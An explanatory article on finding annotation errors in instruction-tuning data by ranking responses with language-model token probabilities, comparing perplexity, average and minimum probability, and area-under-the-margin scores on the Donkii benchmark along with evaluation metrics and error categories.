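# Finding annotation errors in instruction-tuning data with language-model probabilities

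## Instruction data, its errors and the idea of ranking by probability

Large language models learn to follow instructions from datasets that pair each instruction with the response a model should give. Some of those responses are wrong, empty or unusable, and the datasets are usually too big for anyone to read through. Annotation error detection refers to automatic methods for finding the examples likely to contain such flaws. One of the methods that require the least computation uses a language model to calculate the probability of each response, then ranks the responses so that a person can inspect the least probable ones first.

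### Instruction tuning and its data

After its first round of training, on a huge body of ordinary text, a language model can only continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. Such a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, whereas an instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. Instruction tuning is the extra training that teaches a model to respond to instructions. It remains a standard step, and developers usually follow it with further stages such as reinforcement learning.

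This step trains the model on pairs of instructions and responses, some of which also include an input text that the instruction refers to. As in the first round, training adjusts the model's parameters to make each next token (a word or a piece of a word) more probable given the text before it. The one difference that matters here is that the loss, the quantity that training reduces, counts only the tokens of the response, while the instruction serves as context (Xiao and Zhu, 2025, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). The model therefore learns to produce the responses in the data, including any mistakes they contain.

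One of Xiao and Zhu's sample pairs has an instruction that asks for the total price of five apples at 1.20 dollars each, and a response that correctly gives six dollars. *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) lists a flawed pair found in Alpaca, a well-known dataset of 52,000 pairs. The instruction asks for the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. The response gives 6.4, followed by working that correctly adds the numbers to 34 but then divides by 5 to get 6.4 again instead of 6.8. A tired reader could easily miss the error because nearly everything else in the response is right.

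That mistake was generated by a language model. To build Alpaca, researchers repeatedly showed OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a few sample pairs and asked it for new ones. Volunteers have since corrected part of the dataset. Other instruction datasets contain pairs that people wrote themselves, or pairs that researchers converted from older language-processing datasets using prompt templates, which are fixed wordings with slots for the content. A single faulty template can spoil every pair made with it.

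It is not obvious how much these errors harm a trained model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls high-quality data key to performance, but adds that a model can recover from some noise in its instruction data if other training stages follow. Checking every pair by hand is slow. At a minute per pair, Alpaca alone would take one person almost 870 hours, and some later instruction datasets hold around a million pairs.

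### What a token probability is

At every position in a text, a language model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with a phrase that calls for the word "Berlin". A good model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much lower one, and "Paris" a probability much lower than that of "Bonn".

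To write text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. To score text that already exists, nobody needs to pick anything. The program feeds the model the instruction and the finished response, and at each position looks up the probability of the token that actually stands there. Write $x$ for the instruction together with any input, and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the $L$ tokens of the response. The token probability at position $l$ is then

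$$p_l = \Pr(y_l \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}).$$

One run of the model gives these values for all positions. Getting them during instruction tuning takes almost no extra computation, because the training program already computes every $p_l$ for the loss, which is the sum of $-\log p_l$ over the response's tokens. *onPanda* (2026), a tool for annotating model outputs, makes the values easy to see by colouring each token of any given text by its probability, and its description mentions data quality auditing as a use.

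The condition in the formula includes the earlier tokens of the response, whether or not they are correct. In the Alpaca item, a model that can do the division should give a low probability to the 4 in the first "6.4", while the ordinary words around it probably score high. When "6.4" appears again at the end of the working, the first "6.4" is part of the context, so the model may well give the repetition a high probability. A flawed response of some thirty words can thus contain only one token that looks suspicious. The result of any method that turns the whole list $p_1, \dots, p_L$ into a single number depends on how much weight that token gets, and the four scores that Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared weight it differently.

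A response's token probabilities also depend on when in training someone measures them. Training usually runs for several epochs, or full passes over the dataset. Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained their scoring models for ten. The same response has different token probabilities at each epoch, and they tend to rise as the model fits the data more closely. Researchers call the record of a model's predictions over the course of training its training dynamics.

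### Why a wrong response tends to look improbable

All training examples update the same parameters, so a step that makes one response more probable also shifts the probabilities of the others. This makes a sound response more probable, because many other pairs, and much of the text from the first round of training, also contain correct sums and relevant answers. The rest of the data, where it bears on division at all, makes 6.8 more probable, and only this one pair makes the wrong answer, 6.4, more probable.

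*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the same effect with a quantity called self-influence, which measures how far extra weight on a training example lowers the model's loss on that example. Mislabelled examples often have high self-influence because the model must adjust specifically to fit them, while clean examples usually have low self-influence because the model can already fit them from the rest of the data. In the paper's experiment on images of digits, many of the images with high self-influence were ambiguous or badly distorted, or looked like a digit other than the one in the label. Some of these were labelling errors, but others were just hard to read, so high self-influence doesn't always indicate an error.

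There is similar evidence for text. In *Annotation Error Detection*, Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022) reviewed 25 years of error-detection methods and tested 18 of them on classification and labelling tasks, where an annotator picks a label from a fixed list. They report that models typically give a correct label a higher probability than a wrong one, and several of the best methods they tested rely on little more than that. This doesn't automatically carry over to instruction data, where responses are free text, but an observation by Weber-Genzel and colleagues suggests that something similar happens there. They tuned a three-billion-parameter model for 30 epochs on data in which about 8% of the examples were flawed. The model still gave the correct answer to some instructions for which it had seen only an incorrect one, so the single wrong response had evidently not outweighed everything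 else the model had learned.

The argument holds only when errors are rare, so it fails for an error that occurs regularly. T0 was trained on the Public Pool of Prompts, a large collection of converted datasets. One template in that collection asked whether two questions have the same meaning, but a fault made every response an empty string. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that T0 always answered this template with an empty string. Such a model presumably assigns that response a very high probability, so a ranking by probability would place these examples among those least in need of checking.

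Klie and colleagues saw a milder form of this in CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text in which annotators labelled names as persons, places, organisations and so on. They sorted its known errors by how many detection methods caught them. About three quarters of the errors that hardly any method caught were inconsistencies. Most inconsistencies in this dataset were sports teams labelled "place" in some sentences and "organisation" in others, and each label had so many examples that neither looks odd.

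A low probability is a sign that an example disagrees with the rest of the data and with whatever the model learned before. The disagreement can come from an error or from an unusual but good answer, so the usual advice is to have a person check improbable examples. Deleting them without review is also possible, and is an established idea in the selection of training text. Xiao and Zhu describe using small models to drop low-likelihood sequences before a larger model trains on the rest.

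### Rankings for a reviewer with limited time

Klie and colleagues divide detection methods into flaggers, which give each example a yes-or-no verdict, and scorers, which give each example a number that can be used to rank the examples by how suspicious they are. A scorer can be turned into a flagger by choosing a threshold and calling everything beyond it an error, though choosing the threshold is a separate problem. A flagger can't be turned into a scorer, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how likely it is to be right.

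When review time is fixed, the order of the pairs matters most. Suppose a reviewer has two working weeks for Alpaca, enough for about 4,800 pairs at a minute each. With a ranking, the reviewer can start at the top and spend that time on the 4,800 most suspicious pairs. A flagger might instead mark 10,000 pairs without indicating which half to read, or only 500, leaving the reviewer with most of the two weeks and no guidance on where to look next. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose scorers for a similar reason, that a ranking allows finer decisions about what to inspect.

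Two quantities describe how well the reviewer's time was spent. Precision is the share of inspected examples that really are errors. Recall is the share of all errors in the data that the inspection has turned up. Low precision wastes the reviewer's hours on sound examples, and low recall leaves errors behind in the dataset. Both change as the reviewer moves down the list, as a ranking of five examples with errors in places 1 and 4 shows:

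| Place | Example | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | error | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | sound | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | sound | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | error | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| 5 | sound | 2/5 | 2/2 |

Average precision condenses the whole table into one number. It takes the precision at each place where an error stands and averages those values. If a ranking contains $m$ errors and the $i$-th of them stands in place $n_i$, then

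$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{i}{n_i}.$$

Here that gives $(1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$. A perfect ranking, with both errors on top, scores 1, and the worst ranking, with both at the bottom, scores about 0.33. The measure equals the area under the curve that plots precision against recall.

Whether 0.75 is good depends on what a random order would score. The usual estimate is the share of errors in the data, here 2 out of 5, or 0.40, but this is much too low for such a short list. *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* (Bestgen, 2015) lists all ten possible orders for five items, two of them relevant, and their mean score is 0.593. Three of the ten orders score 0.75 or higher, so the ranking in the table could easily be luck.

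The rule fails because average precision looks only at places where an error stands, and there the error itself is part of the count. An error in first place always contributes a precision of 1, however rare errors are. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derive a closed formula for the random score. For a complete ranking of $N$ examples with $m$ errors it reduces to

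$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{AP}] = \frac{m-1}{N-1} + \frac{N-m}{N(N-1)}\,H_N, \qquad H_N = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1N.$$

With $N=5$ and $m=2$ this gives 0.593 again. The second term causes the gap between the exact value and the rule of thumb, and it shrinks quickly as the list grows. Bestgen found that the gap was below 0.01 in every case tried with at least 600 items. The share of errors is therefore a fair baseline for rankings of realistic length.

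That baseline changes with the share of errors in the data, so average precision is hard to interpret on its own. An average precision of 0.5 would be excellent for a dataset in which 2% of the examples are errors (roughly the rate Klie and colleagues cite for several popular collections), but no better than chance for one in which half are. Computing recall or average precision also requires knowing the total number of errors, which nobody knows for a dataset that still needs cleaning. Evaluating a scoring method therefore requires data in which people have already marked the errors. No such data existed for instruction tuning until Weber-Genzel and colleagues built Donkii, a benchmark of three instruction datasets with marked errors. Donkii made it possible to test how far a reviewer can trust a ranking by token probability, and which way of combining the probabilities into one number gives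 the best ranking.

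## Four ways to turn token probabilities into one score

Two of the four scores that Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared come from methods for checking single labels, where a model gives one probability per item in each epoch, so there are no tokens to combine. Average probability comes from a measure called confidence, and area under the margin was used under the same name on labelled images. Both scores are easier to follow in the single-label setting.

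### Scores for a single label

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained a language model called RoBERTa-large on datasets in which every item has one label from a short list. After each epoch they recorded the probability that the model gave to the label in the dataset. An item's confidence is the mean of those values over all $E$ epochs:

$$\mathrm{confidence}(x, y) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y \mid x)$$

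Here $p_e(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the assigned label $y$ for item $x$ after epoch $e$. The name "confidence" can mislead, because an item has low confidence when the model is almost certain of a different label. One of the paper's examples comes from WinoGrande, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences with two options each. The sentence contrasts Amy's meticulous handwriting with Cynthia's, which is sloppy, and leaves a blank for the one who was careless. The dataset gives Amy as the answer, and the item has low confidence.

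A large model eventually fits most of the labels it trains on, including wrong ones, so probabilities from the last epoch alone may not distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. Suppose two items both finish training at a probability of 0.95. The model learned the first at once, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95 over four epochs, and the second slowly, with 0.05, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.95. Their confidences, which are the means over the four epochs, are 0.94 and 0.48.

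Swayamdipta and colleagues also defined correctness, the share of epochs in which the model predicts the assigned label, and variability, the standard deviation of the label's probability across epochs. Neither is much use for ranking suspicious items. Correctness has only $E+1$ possible values, so thousands of items tie. Variability is low both for items the model gets right in every epoch and for items it gets wrong in every epoch. Confidence doesn't have these problems, though it depends somewhat on chance. On WinoGrande, the average correlation between training runs with different random seeds was at least 0.75, which is high, but individual items can still change rank between runs.

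Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, worked with image classifiers and compared the assigned label with its strongest rival. They used logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each label before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_{e,i}$ is the logit of label $i$ after epoch $e$, the area under the margin is

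$$\mathrm{AUM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Bigl(z_{e,y} - \max_{i \neq y} z_{e,i}\Bigr)$$

The expression in brackets is the margin. It is positive when the network predicts the assigned label and negative when it predicts another, so a low margin suggests the label may be wrong.

Pleiss and colleagues illustrate how the rest of the data affects a mislabelled example with a photograph of a bird labelled as a dog. Training on that photograph pushes the model's prediction for it towards "dog", while training on the many correctly labelled birds pushes it towards "bird". The bird logit stays higher than the dog logit for most of training, so the average margin is negative. A photograph of an uncommon breed of dog is also slow to learn, but its label is consistent with the labels of other dog photographs. In their plots of hard-to-learn dogs, the dog logit still rose above all the others.

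The margin at any single epoch is noisy. In a plot of one clean and one mislabelled image, the two margins crossed several times during training, while their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs. The full procedure stops measuring the margin before the first drop in the learning rate, roughly halfway through a normal training run, because after that the network converges and memorises the wrong labels.

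### With two labels, margin and probability agree

Weber and Plank (2023), in *ActiveAED*, adapted the margin for text classification. Their method asks a person to correct the most suspicious items, retrains the model and ranks the rest again. They replaced the logits with probabilities and swapped the order of the subtraction, so that a high value is suspicious:

$$s(x, y) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Bigl(\max_{y' \neq y} p_e(y' \mid x) - p_e(y \mid x)\Bigr)$$

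When there are only two possible labels, this gives exactly the same ranking as confidence. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the only rival has probability $1 - p_e(y \mid x)$, and the expression in brackets equals $1 - 2p_e(y \mid x)$. Averaging over the epochs gives

$$s(x, y) = 1 - 2 \cdot \mathrm{confidence}(x, y)$$

An item with lower confidence therefore always has a higher $s$, and items that tie on one score tie on the other. This fits Weber and Plank's results on IMDb, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, where both scores reached an average precision of 30.1% and the version with logits reached 27.5%.

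With only two labels, the logit version differs only because scores are averaged over epochs. Softmax makes the difference between two logits equal to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, here $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This rises with $p$, so within one epoch it also gives the same ranking. Suppose one item has a probability of 0.6 in both of two epochs, and another has 0.2 and then 0.99. The mean probabilities are 0.600 and 0.595, so the second item is very slightly more suspicious. The mean logit margins are 0.41 and 1.60, so the first item is clearly more suspicious. Near 0 and 1, small changes in probability produce large changes in the logit margin, so the second item's 0.99 outweighs its 0.2.

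The proof fails with three or more labels, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position. If the token in the response has a probability of 0.3, confidence is 0.3 however the other 0.7 is distributed, but the reversed margin changes. It is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ if one other token holds all of the 0.7, and $0.01 - 0.3 = -0.29$ if the 0.7 is spread over hundreds of tokens, the largest at 0.01.

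### From one label to a whole response

The probability of an entire response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every additional token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of about 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has about 0.00003. Using this product as the score would rank long responses as the most likely errors, almost regardless of their quality.

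Bhatnagar, Ganesh and Kann (2022), in *CHIA*, used an average instead. To find the sentences most worth translating into languages with little training data, they extended confidence to translations by taking the mean token probability over all positions and epochs. Apart from the sign, this is the average probability in Donkii. They selected sentences with high variability rather than low confidence, so they did not yet test the score as an error detector. They also note in a caption that their experiments used the loss in place of the probability.

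For the four scores in Donkii, let $p_{e,l}$ be the probability of the token at position $l$ after epoch $e$, and let $q_{e,l}$ be the highest probability of any other token at that position. Weber-Genzel and colleagues defined every score so that a high value suggests an annotation error, which is why the formulas have minus signs.

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, averaged over epochs:

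$$\mathrm{PPL} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Bigl(\prod_{l=1}^{L} p_{e,l}\Bigr)^{-1/L}$$

Perplexity equals $e$ (the base of the natural logarithm) raised to the mean loss per token. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 5 means that the tokens were as improbable, on the whole, as if the model had given five candidates equal probability at each position.

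Average probability and minimum probability use the same values more directly:

$$P_\mu = -\frac{1}{EL}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_{e,l} \qquad\qquad P_{\min} = -\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\min_{l}\, p_{e,l}$$

The area under the margin also requires the strongest rival at each position:

$$\mathrm{AUM} = \frac{1}{EL}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl(q_{e,l} - p_{e,l}\bigr)$$

This score differs from the one Pleiss and colleagues defined under the same name in 2020. Like Weber and Plank's version, it uses probabilities instead of logits and reverses the sign, so high values are suspicious rather than low ones. For sentences with a label on every word, Weber and Plank took the highest token score in the sentence, but the Donkii formula takes the mean.

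The margin is the mean probability of the strongest rivals minus the mean probability of the tokens in the response. The second term is the average probability, so the margin adds only the strength of the rivals. This matters where many wordings would do equally well. Suppose every token of one response has a probability of 0.3 with no rival above 0.1, and every token of another has 0.4 with a rival at 0.5. The first response is more suspicious by average probability (0.3 against 0.4), but the second is more suspicious by the margin (+0.1 against at most −0.2), because the model gave a higher probability to another token at each position.

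All four scores combine the tokens within an epoch first and then average over the epochs. For the average probability and the margin, the order makes no difference, so a single factor of $1/(EL)$ covers both averages. For the minimum, the least probable token may differ between epochs. The order affects perplexity most, because perplexity has no upper limit and is usually highest early in training. If a response has perplexities of 50, 4 and 2 over three epochs, the mean is 18.7, and the first epoch accounts for 16.7 of it. A single epoch can't dominate the average probability to the same degree, since each epoch contributes at most $1/E$. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried a variant of each score that uses only the last epoch.

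### Two responses that the scores rank differently

The table compares two four-token responses, scored after a single epoch. In response A, the model gave three tokens a high probability and the last one a probability near zero. In response B, it gave every token a moderate probability, but each time gave a different token a slightly higher one. The table omits the minus signs.

| | Response A | Response B | More suspicious |
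|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | |
| Strongest rivals | 0.05, 0.1, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | |
| Average probability | 0.65 | 0.40 | B |
| Area under the margin | −0.38 | +0.10 | B |
| Perplexity | 3.52 | 2.50 | A |
| Minimum probability | 0.01 | 0.40 | A |

Response A's four token probabilities add up to 2.61, so their average is 0.65. The rivals' probabilities add up to 1.10, so their average is 0.275. Subtracting response A's unrounded average, 0.6525, from the rivals' average gives −0.38. The product of response A's four probabilities is 0.00648. Its fourth root is 0.284, and the inverse of that is 3.52.

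A resembles the Alpaca item with the wrong mean, where one number is wrong and the words around it are ordinary. B could be a response that answers a different question, or a good answer in a style that the model rarely produces. The formulas alone can't determine which one a reviewer should check first, because that depends on what the errors in the dataset look like and how often good responses look like A or B.

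The disagreement follows from a general inequality. For any list of probabilities, the minimum is at most the geometric mean, which is at most the arithmetic mean. These are 0.01, 0.28 and 0.65 in A, and all three are 0.40 in B because its tokens are equally probable. In *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, İnce, Zeraati and colleagues (2023) compared the two means as measures of how hard a training example is. They consider the geometric mean more discriminative because it lies much closer to the lowest probability. However, their data were synthetic and free of annotation errors, and a measure that is good at finding difficult examples may not be good at finding wrong ones.

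### How much a single token can change

If one token's probability changes from $p$ to $p'$ and the others stay the same, the average changes by $(p' - p)/L$. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one token can move the average by at most $1/L$. The perplexity changes by the factor $(p/p')^{1/L}$, which grows without limit as $p'$ approaches 0. In response A, lowering the last token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the average from 0.6525 to 0.6500, which would hardly change the response's place in a ranking. The same change raises the perplexity from 3.52 to 11.15.

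Perplexity depends only on the ratio by which a token's probability changes, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 has the same effect as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The second fall lowers the average probability forty times as much as the first. Perplexity therefore depends heavily on how improbable the worst tokens are, while the average differs little between a bad token with a probability of one in a hundred and one with a probability of one in a million.

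The root in the formula weakens this effect as responses get longer. To double the perplexity, one token has to become 16 times less probable in a four-token response, but about a trillion times ($2^{40}$) less probable in a 40-token response. Suppose the last token of response A appeared in a 40-token response where every other token has a probability of 0.9. The perplexity would be 1.24, far below the 2.50 of response B, and the average would be 0.88. The minimum would still be 0.01, so only the minimum would rank this response as more suspicious than B.

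Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, describe the same kind of masking in text that a model generates itself. They studied systems in which a small model answers first and a larger one takes over when the first answer looks uncertain. A model may assign high probability to the articles and other grammatical words in an answer but low probability to the one name the question asks for. Summing or averaging over all tokens can then make the answer look reliable.

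Donkii computes the margin from probabilities instead of logits, which makes it behave much more like the average probability and less like perplexity. Each token contributes a value between −1 and 1, so one token can move the score by at most $2/L$, a limit similar to that of the average probability. With logits, a token's margin is $\log(p/q)$, which has no lower limit. Averaged over the tokens, and with Pleiss and colleagues' sign, the logit margin would be 0.84 for response A and −0.22 for response B, so B would still be the more suspicious. If the probability of A's last token fell to 0.0001, A's logit margin would fall to −0.31 and the order would reverse, but its margin on probabilities would barely change, staying at about −0.38.

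### Length

Of the four scores, the minimum is the most affected by length, because adding a token to a response can lower it but never raise it. Suppose that 2% of the tokens in sound responses have a probability below 0.05 because the writer chose an unusual word, and that these tokens occur independently. A sound response of 5 tokens then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. For 50 tokens the chance is 64%, and for 200 it is 98%. Real tokens aren't independent, but longer responses are still more likely to contain one. In a dataset with responses of very different lengths, ranking by the minimum will therefore place many long, correct responses near the top of the list of suspected errors.

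The means are also biased by length. Gupta and colleagues used several scores to rank French-to-English translations from FLAN-T5 Base, a small instruction-tuned model. The translations with the lowest sum of log probabilities, which gives the same ranking as the product, were notably long. Those with the lowest mean log probability, which gives the same ranking as perplexity, were short. The minimum again picked out longer ones. Short translations probably had lower means because token probabilities tended to rise with position, so the uncertain opening tokens make up a larger share of a short text. The same reasoning applies to the average probability, which they did not test. It probably also applies to responses that someone else wrote, since later tokens have more context there too, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

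A score's link with length isn't always a defect. The longest translations in their data often repeated the same phrase, so length carried some information about quality. They objected to the sum because it overstated the connection.

They also tested how well each score worked for choosing which answers to pass on to the larger model, compared with choosing at random. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the minimum did 13% worse than random and the mean log probability 4% better. On a set of questions in Swahili, the minimum did 7% better than random and the mean log probability 5% worse. Passing on uncertain answers is a different task from finding annotation errors, but these reversals are a good reason not to expect one way of combining token probabilities to work best on every dataset.

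The choice of score matters less for very short responses. With one token and one epoch, the average and the minimum both equal the token's probability $p$, and the perplexity is $1/p$, so all three give the same ranking. The margin can still rank responses differently because it also depends on the rival. With several epochs, the average and the minimum of a one-token response are still identical, but perplexity can give a different ranking. For example, a response with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 over two epochs has a mean probability of 0.5 and a mean perplexity of 5.56, while a response with 0.4 in both epochs has a mean probability of 0.4 and a mean perplexity of 2.5. The second response is more suspicious by average probability but less suspicious by perplexity.

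Much instruction data is close to this case. Responses average six and nine words in two of the three Donkii datasets, and 44 in the third. In the extreme case of an empty response, $L = 0$ and all four formulas are undefined. To catch empty responses, a program has to count the end-of-response marker as a token.

### The same scores in other notation

Other researchers have used several of these quantities under different names. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), on detecting made-up statements in a model's own output, defines two scores, the mean and the maximum of $-\log p$ over a sentence. The first is the logarithm of the perplexity, and the second is $-\log$ of the minimum probability. Logarithms preserve order, so for a single model these scores give the same rankings as perplexity and minimum probability. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) addresses the same problem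 for sentences that have a label on every word. Its ways of scoring a sentence include the average and the product of the word scores, and it notes that the product emphasizes the worst words more while still depending on all of them.

A less obvious case is a score for generated text from Taneja and Goel (2024), in *Can Active Label Correction Improve LLM-based Modular AI Systems?* They wanted to clean up labels that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, had assigned, and took $1 - p(y \mid x)$ as the probability that a label is wrong. In an appendix they extend this to a text $y$ of $n$ tokens, without an experiment:

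$$m(x, y) = 1 - P(y \mid x)^{1/n}$$

$P(y \mid x)$ is the product of the $n$ token probabilities, so its $n$-th root is their geometric mean, which is the inverse of the perplexity. The score is therefore

$$m(x, y) = 1 - \frac{1}{\mathrm{PPL}}$$

This score rises whenever the perplexity rises, so for a single model the two give the same ranking. Response A scores 0.72 and response B 0.60. The score is conveniently between 0 and 1, but it isn't a probability of error. A correct response with moderately unusual wording could score 0.60 as easily as a wrong one.

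The match is exact only if one doesn't average over epochs. Suppose one response has perplexities of 10 and 1.1 in two epochs, and another has 3 in both. The mean perplexities are 5.55 and 3, so the first is more suspicious. If one converts each epoch's perplexity to $1 - 1/\mathrm{PPL}$ before averaging, the scores are 0.50 and 0.67, and the second is more suspicious. The inverse perplexity that İnce and colleagues used also makes the second more suspicious, because they took the geometric mean in each epoch and then averaged over epochs. Two programs described as ranking by perplexity can therefore produce different lists from the same training run.

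## What counts as an error, and what else makes a response improbable

Ranking responses by probability helps a reviewer only if the improbable ones are often wrong. Checking this requires a definition of an error, which is harder to give for free text than for a label from a fixed list. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had to decide what counts as an error before they could mark any in Donkii.

### Six kinds of error

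They sorted the flaws they found in their samples into six categories. The table gives one example of each.

| Category | Instruction | Response | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | Answer a science question by choosing option A, B, C or D | "1" | 1 is not an option |
| Factual or arithmetical error | Calculate the average of 10, 12 and 15 | 12.67 | The average is 12.33 |
| Noise | Write an essay on the benefits of public transport; the input field contains "No input required." | An ordinary essay | Stray text in the input |
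| Underspecified input | Summarise an article about an animal rescue in a tweet; the input is just "The article" | A tweet about 63 rescued bears | There is no article, so the bears are made up |
| Wrong modality | Plan how to use a photo in a marketing campaign; the input is a placeholder for an image | General advice about using the photo | A text-only model can't see a photo |
| Formatting | Name something that led to an event in a short story | A sentence containing "togotothe" | Missing spaces |

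The first category, the broadest, also includes empty responses, reversed yes/no answers, ungrammatical sentences, and responses that are related to the instruction but don't follow it, such as code for calculating an average when the instruction asks for the average itself. The list isn't exhaustive, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues deliberately left out toxic or unsafe content, which they thought needed separate treatment.

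The categories differ a lot in how much of the problem is visible in the response. Noise accounts for 77 of the 146 errors marked in the Alpaca part of Donkii. In the example above, the noise is in the input, and the essay itself is neither wrong nor unusable. All four scores are calculated from the response's token probabilities, so they can detect stray text in the input only if it makes the response less probable. The three unnecessary words in this input probably change the essay's probability very little.

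### How the annotators handled doubtful cases

The annotators judged pairs by comparing them. For Alpaca, they compared each of 300 pairs missing from the volunteer-corrected version with the most similar pair in that version. Three annotators, who did not know which version each pair came from, decided whether one was clearly better. They marked an error only if all three agreed after discussion. The evaluation treats all other pairs as unknown and excludes them.

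Their written guidelines cover several cases where it isn't obvious what to do:

- **Answers that go out of date.** A question about the current president of the United States is worse than one about the 46th president, because the answer to the first will change. A response can therefore be correct when someone writes it and still count against the pair.
- **Matters of taste.** If an annotator's preference feels strongly subjective, the two pairs are equal. The same applies if both responses can be read as correct, or if the annotator is unsure whether something is an error.
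- **A good response to a poor instruction.** Clumsy wording doesn't count as an error. An instruction does count if nobody could guess what the user wants, for example if it says only to "process" a list of numbers.

The last rule can count a response as an error even when many users would accept it. In one pair marked as an error, the instruction is to sort ten fruits into three categories, but it doesn't name the categories. The response sorts the fruits into three groups anyway. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a model should ask for missing information instead of inventing it, so they count such pairs as errors. But if nearly every other response in the dataset answers straight away, a model trained on that dataset will probably assign a much lower probability to a clarifying question than to an invented answer.

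Even the factual rule is hard to apply. In the guidelines' example, the instruction asks for the most popular song released so far in 2020. One response names "Blinding Lights" and the other "The Box". The guidelines rate the first as better because "The Box" came out in 2019. But "Blinding Lights" also came out that year, in late November, so both responses are wrong by that test.

Whether a pair is an error can also depend on the model someone wants to train. The annotators assumed a text-only model with no access to tools, so they counted any instruction that required opening a web page as flawed. Many current models can open web pages and read images. For them, a request to summarise a linked article is reasonable, and the pair is an error only if the summary doesn't match the article.

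The annotators were a fairly uniform group of researchers and one student, yet they disagreed substantially in some cases. They sometimes missed important details and changed their minds during the discussion. Because they settled the labels together, there is no reliable estimate of how often they would have agreed independently. Leaving out the doubtful cases makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but probably makes the benchmark easier than a real dataset, where a reviewer must also handle doubtful cases.

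### Difficult examples

A response can also be improbable because the task is difficult. Swayamdipta and colleagues tested how well low confidence (the mean probability of the assigned label over training) indicates a wrong label. They switched the answers to 1% of the training items in WinoGrande, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences, choosing from items with high confidence to avoid switching answers that were already wrong. When they retrained the model, the switched items moved towards lower confidence.

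They then trained a simple linear classifier to recognise switched items from their confidence alone. It made no mistakes on a test set built in the same way. Then they applied it to the original data, where any errors were real. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande items, and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample of flagged and unflagged items without seeing the original labels or the classifier's verdicts:

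| Dataset | Flagged items with a wrong or ambiguous label | Unflagged items with a wrong or ambiguous label |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | 76% | 4% |

So low confidence is informative, but between a quarter and a third of the flagged items were correct and presumably just difficult. The perfect score on switched items made the problem look easier than it was, because a switched answer to an easy question is very easy to spot.

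The right-hand column suggests that many doubtful labels don't have unusually low confidence. If 13% of the unflagged WinoGrande items have a wrong or ambiguous label, that is about 5,000 items, compared with about 20 among the flagged ones. The same calculation for SNLI gives roughly 19,000 missed and 11,000 found. These estimates are very rough. The sample was meant to contain 50 items from each group, so the 4% for SNLI represents about two items, and the WinoGrande classifier flagged only 31 items in total.

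Difficult examples can also be the most useful ones to train on. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models on only a third of the data, chosen in different ways, and tested them on held-out WinoGrande items and on a separately collected set of similar puzzles:

| Training data | WinoGrande accuracy | Accuracy on the separate puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
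| Third with the lowest confidence | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |

An error-detection ranking puts the lowest-confidence third of the data first, but training on that third worked better than training on a random third, and much better than training on the highest-confidence third. The results on three other datasets were mostly similar. The largest gain was on a set of deliberately misleading reading-comprehension questions, where the lowest-confidence third reached 83.3% and a random third 78.3%. On one of the two standard test sets for MultiNLI, another sentence-pair dataset, the lowest-confidence third did slightly worse than the random third (89.5% against 89.8%).

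Deleting improbable examples without looking at them could therefore remove some of the most valuable data. It doesn't follow that wrong labels are good for training. Only a few percent of the labels in such datasets are typically wrong, so even if all of them had low confidence, most of the lowest third would be correctly labeled.

### Legitimate disagreement

For some items, more than one label is reasonable. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared the model's confidence with human agreement on the part of SNLI where five people had labelled each item. The model was trained only on the majority label, yet its confidence was often low where the annotators had disagreed. It is therefore unclear whether a probability can be used to distinguish a mistake from a reasonable minority opinion.

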